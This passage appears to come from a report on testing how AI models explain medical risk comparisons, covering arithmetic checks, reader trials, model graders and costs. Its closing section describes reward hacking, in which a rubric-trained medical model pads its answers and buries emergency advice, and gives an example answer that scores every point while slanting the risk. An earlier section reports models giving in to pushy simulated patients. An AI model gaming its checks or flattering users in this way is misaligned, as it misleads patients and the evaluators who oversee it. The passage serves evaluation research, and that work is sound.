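|---|---|---|
| Outcome | none, only a dose | none, only a dose |
| Group | not stated | not stated |
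| Period | one scan | "a few months" |
| Exposure | CT, part of the body not stated | natural sources, country not stated |
| Number in the answer | 10 mSv | none |
| Number in the source | 10 mSv | 3 mSv a year, or 0.25 mSv a month |

At 0.25 mSv a month, a person takes 40 months to receive 10 mSv. If "a few months" means four, the answer is wrong by a factor of ten. Even if it means six, the answer is wrong by a factor of nearly seven. Testers should decide what such phrases mean before they see any answers. With the lower German figure, the scan equals 57 months of background radiation, which makes the error larger. The two background figures differ by a factor of about 1.4, so testers shouldn't penalise an answer for an error of that size.

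Testers can also use the record to find the possible source of an error. Six months of background radiation is the right comparison for a low-dose chest scan of 1.5 mSv, so the model may have applied a correct comparison to the wrong scan.

Some comparisons, such as the one between the AstraZeneca vaccine and the pill, pass the first four steps but fail the fifth because the two sides don't match. The calibration score for likelihood phrases would miss both this fault and the error about the scan, because it measures only whether stronger phrases go with larger chances.

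Testers should report both the share of answers that give a usable figure and the share of those figures that are wrong, because a model can avoid wrong figures by never giving any. Checklists such as ebmNucleus and MAPPinfo help with the first measure. For the second, a language model can do much of the work of extracting figures, but ordinary software should do the arithmetic.

### Asking the same question in different ways

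Two accurate answers can leave opposite impressions. For a 10 mSv scan, an assistant might tell an anxious patient that the dose equals three years of natural radiation, and tell a calm patient that it equals 100 chest X-rays. If anxious patients regularly get the first comparison, the user's mood is determining how large the risk looks.

Testers can check whether a user's tone changes the risk an assistant states by writing one question in several versions that contain the same facts. One version might be neutral, another frightened ("I'm terrified of this scan"), and a third hopeful ("It's basically nothing, isn't it?"). Testers should send each version perhaps 20 times and see whether the figures and comparators in the answers differ more between versions than within them. They should not compare the overall similarity of the texts, because a kinder tone for the frightened user is fine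 as long as the risk stays the same. This fault is realistic, since anxious wording did change the numbers that chatbots attached to words such as "rare".

Testers can check an assistant's arithmetic by asking for the same comparison in both directions. If the assistant says a scan equals 3.3 years of background radiation, it should also say that a year of background radiation equals about 0.3 scans, because the two numbers should multiply to about 1. If it says a tenth of a scan instead, the product is 0.33, and at least one answer is wrong. Testers can find this error without knowing the true dose.

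Users also push back. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients in emergency care pressed models to agree to their requests. Two doctors read 95 of the conversations and judged that the model gave in during about 45% of them. To test risk comparisons, a simulated user could reply "So there's no risk at all?" and testers could record whether the assistant repeats, softens or drops its figure.

Another variation removes information from the user's message. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations to see whether models noticed that something was missing. A test of risk comparisons could delete the user's age. A good answer would ask for the age, or give a figure for all adults and say that it covers all adults.

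These tests are easy to run, but consistency is only a minimum requirement. A model can pass them by always making the same mistake, such as equating a 10 mSv scan with a few months of background radiation.

### Testing answers on readers

None of these checks shows what people believe after reading an answer. To find out, testers can randomly assign people to read different answers and then ask them for an estimate, such as how many of 10,000 patients like them would get pancreatitis. A control group should answer the same question without seeing any comparison.

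Each estimate then gets an error score:

Error = |log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value)|

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate that is double or half the true value scores 0.3, and one that is ten times too high or too low scores 1. The average estimates from heart patients in Knapp and colleagues' study show why this score works better than subtracting one percentage from the other.

| What patients read | True risk | Average estimate | Error in percentage points | Error on the log scale |
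|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation is "common" | 2.5% | 34% | 31.5 | 1.13 |
| Constipation affects 2.5% | 2.5% | 8% | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| Pancreatitis is "rare" | 0.04% | 18% | 18.0 | 2.65 |
| Pancreatitis affects 0.04% | 0.04% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.70 |

Patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of 450, while those who read "common" overestimated it by a factor of about 14. The log scale reflects this difference, but in percentage points "common" seems to mislead more.

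A real test should score each reader separately and report the median, since a few wild guesses can distort an average. It should also report how many people guessed too high and how many too low, because the formula treats false alarm and false reassurance alike. Zero has no logarithm, so testers need to set a smallest allowed estimate in advance or count zeros separately. Sometimes the true value is uncertain. For the CT scan, Martin's margin of error gives a range of roughly 2 to 15 deaths in 10,000, and it would be unfair to mark down a reader whose estimate falls within that range.

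The test should include large risks as well as small ones. An assistant could have done well on the Fukushima question by reassuring people about every risk, but on a mixed test that approach would improve some estimates and worsen others.

A test should also check whether people's concern rises with the risk. When Freeman and colleagues designed their COVID-19 displays, they started from a list of measures by Weinstein and Sandman. Two of these are whether people facing a higher dose of a hazard perceive more risk, and whether people facing a more dangerous hazard do. The list also includes objective understanding and whether people given the same risk respond alike. In Freeman and colleagues' first survey, people's sense of their own chance of dying from COVID-19 was only weakly related to a rough estimate of their actual chance (a correlation of 0.4). A good explanation should strengthen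 that relationship.

Testers could show three groups of readers the same answer from an assistant and change only the risk, giving it as 1 in 10,000 for one group, 1 in 1,000 for another and 1 in 100 for the third. If all three groups are equally worried, something else in the answer is overriding the effect of the number.

Finally, testers should record what people would decide, without assuming that more scans or more vaccinations are better. They can vary the benefit as well as the harm. People should be more willing to take a migraine tablet that helps 5,000 in 10,000 people than one that helps 500 in 10,000, and a good answer makes this difference clearer. Testers can also add a comparison that has no bearing on the decision, such as the risk of dying in a car crash. If people's willingness changes but their estimates of the risk get no better, the comparison has probably influenced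 them without informing them. However, hypothetical choices are a weak guide to what patients do.

### Why trust and satisfaction cannot replace this

Ratings are easier to collect than estimates, and developers rely on them. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other doctors. The panel judged accuracy, communication and helpfulness for health decisions, among other things. Doctors are well placed to notice a medical error, but they already know roughly what "rare" means, so they can't easily tell how a patient will understand it. The announcement reports no test of patients' understanding.

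Readers' own ratings were a poor guide to understanding in the Fukushima survey and to scientific quality in the hospital waiting rooms, so a test that rewarded satisfaction could favour the worse answer.

Lower trust doesn't prove better judgement either. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether warnings about chatbots help people decide when to use them for health information. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four first read cards describing specific risks of language models, framed either generally or around health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations.

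The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But people were no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. They averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. In their comments, many people said they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

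Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct excessive trust. That may be right, since the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and lowered their trust most after reading the cards. But everyone saw the same answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the cards helped people tell a good answer from a bad one or only made them trust every answer less. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how confident people felt about relying on a chatbot, not whether people relied on it wisely.

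The cards also required more attention than an ordinary notice. People had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and later write a short reflection. The comparison group did none of this. A notice that users can ignore would probably have a smaller effect.

A more useful test would keep the same design but show half of each group the correct comparison for a CT scan and the other half the version that is wrong by a factor of ten. If the notice works, it should lower people's trust in the wrong answer more than in the correct one, and the error should distort their estimates of the dose less than it would without the notice.

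### What human trials cost

A single trial of this kind is affordable. Zhou and colleagues paid participants $6 each for a study lasting about half an hour, or roughly $3,000 in total. Freeman and colleagues paid 5,520 people £2.50 each, or £13,800 in total. These sums exclude the researchers' time and the recruitment companies' fees.

Detecting small differences takes more people. A test needs about 525 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, by an ordinary sample-size calculation. At $6 each, comparing two versions of one answer would cost about $6,300. Doing this for 50 common questions would cost $315,000, or about $63,000 if each person read five answers. A large developer could afford that but would have to repeat the test for each new model. A hospital or university group might not be able to afford even one round of testing.

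Paid online panels also miss some of the people who matter most. Zhou and colleagues note that their panel tends to be younger and better educated than the American public. Sick and frightened people may read a risk differently, but testers can't ethically show them misleading answers about their own treatment.

### Model graders and simulated readers

Because human trials are slow and expensive, developers often use language models as graders. These work best when the question has a clear answer. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports 89% agreement with human experts on 13,290 factual statements in summaries of hospital stays, but 73% on more subjective ratings of mental health counselling. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini's grades matched those of trained human markers on 95% of 3,864 items, all from one model's answers. *MedRealMM* (2026)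 found that three model graders' results matched those of a panel of doctors about as closely as they matched one another.

When most answers are accurate, a grader can agree with clinicians often and still miss many errors. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether a HealthBench answer was factually accurate. The clinicians agreed with each other in 3,847 cases, and GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in 88% of those. A grader that passed every answer would also have matched them in 88%. Of the 451 answers that both clinicians judged inaccurate, GPT-4.1 passed 246, or 55%. The clinicians could have been wrong about some of these, and newer graders may do better, but a test of risk figures needs a grader that catches inaccurate answers.

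Afrasyab compared four newer graders with two independent clinicians on 50 answers to the shortened conversations. The graders judged that between 66% and 84% of the answers handled the missing information appropriately, while the clinicians put it at 52% and 70%, so the graders' apparent leniency depends partly on which clinician is right. Graders also tended to favour models from their own company. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but that is the lowest value possible with four graders and four models. The sample was small, and many of the deletions cut a message off mid-word or left a question the model could still answer.

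Using several graders is only a partial safeguard, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 wrong verdicts by one grader on HealthBench with those of three language models. The three repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. In *SycoEval-EM*, a panel of three models agreed almost perfectly with doctors about when a model had given in to a patient. But the panel never labelled a conversation as avoiding the issue, while the doctors used that label in 5% and 11% of cases. Evasion is a common failure in answers about risk, so testers shouldn't assume that a grader will detect it.

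*AI Consilium* (2026) cites research in which even the best of five model graders matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria, and it recommends checking a grader separately on each criterion. To check a grader on risk comparisons, testers could take 100 correct answers, change "2 in 10,000" to "2 in 1,000" in half of them, and count how many of the changes the grader finds. If it finds nearly all of them, testers can reasonably use it for the faithfulness test. They have less reason to trust a model's verdict on whether a comparison is fair to a particular reader, because that question is much less clear-cut.

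Simulated readers are harder to justify. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared people with language models acting as users in tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were polite in 39% of their messages, against 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The study concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. It didn't test how simulated users read risk figures. But chatbots have given a lower number for "rare" than people do, so a simulated patient might make the word look less misleading than it is. Testers can still use simulated readers to find confusing sentences before paying real ones.

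### Training a model to pass the test

A developer with a good checklist will be tempted to train a model on it. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the model can learn to score higher without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model that wrote four times as much after being trained on a list of criteria. It covered more of the required points but did worse on doctors' criteria that weren't used in its training. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared 2,000 characters in. Two other models compared the answers without seeing any criteria and preferred those of the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all. The same graders preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing, so such training doesn't always do harm.

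A better grader doesn't fix gaps in the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong graders given the criteria preferred the trained medical model on 86% of prompts, while equally strong graders without the criteria preferred the untrained model on 78%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for reward hacking by grading each answer twice, with the grader used in training and with a stronger one. This can reveal a model that has learned to fool a weak grader, but not one that exploits a gap in the criteria, because both graders use the same criteria.

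A checklist for risk comparisons would have gaps too. Suppose it rewards an absolute risk, a baseline, a period, a group and a matching outcome. A model could earn every point with this answer:

> Over a lifetime, the scan causes about 5 extra cancer deaths among 10,000 average patients. About 2,000 of those patients would die of cancer anyway, so the scan adds only one four-hundredth to a risk you already live with.

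Both numbers match the FDA's, and both refer to cancer deaths in the same people. But the words "only" and "already live with" turn a correct baseline into an argument for having the scan. A model could also frighten people and still earn every point, by adding that a million such scans would kill 500. Banning particular words would help only until the model used others to the same effect.

Length penalties like OpenAI's make it harder to score points by writing more, but both of these answers are short. Developers can also keep some criteria out of training and change them regularly. The reader test is the most important to hold back because it measures what people believe and decide, whatever words the model has learned to use.
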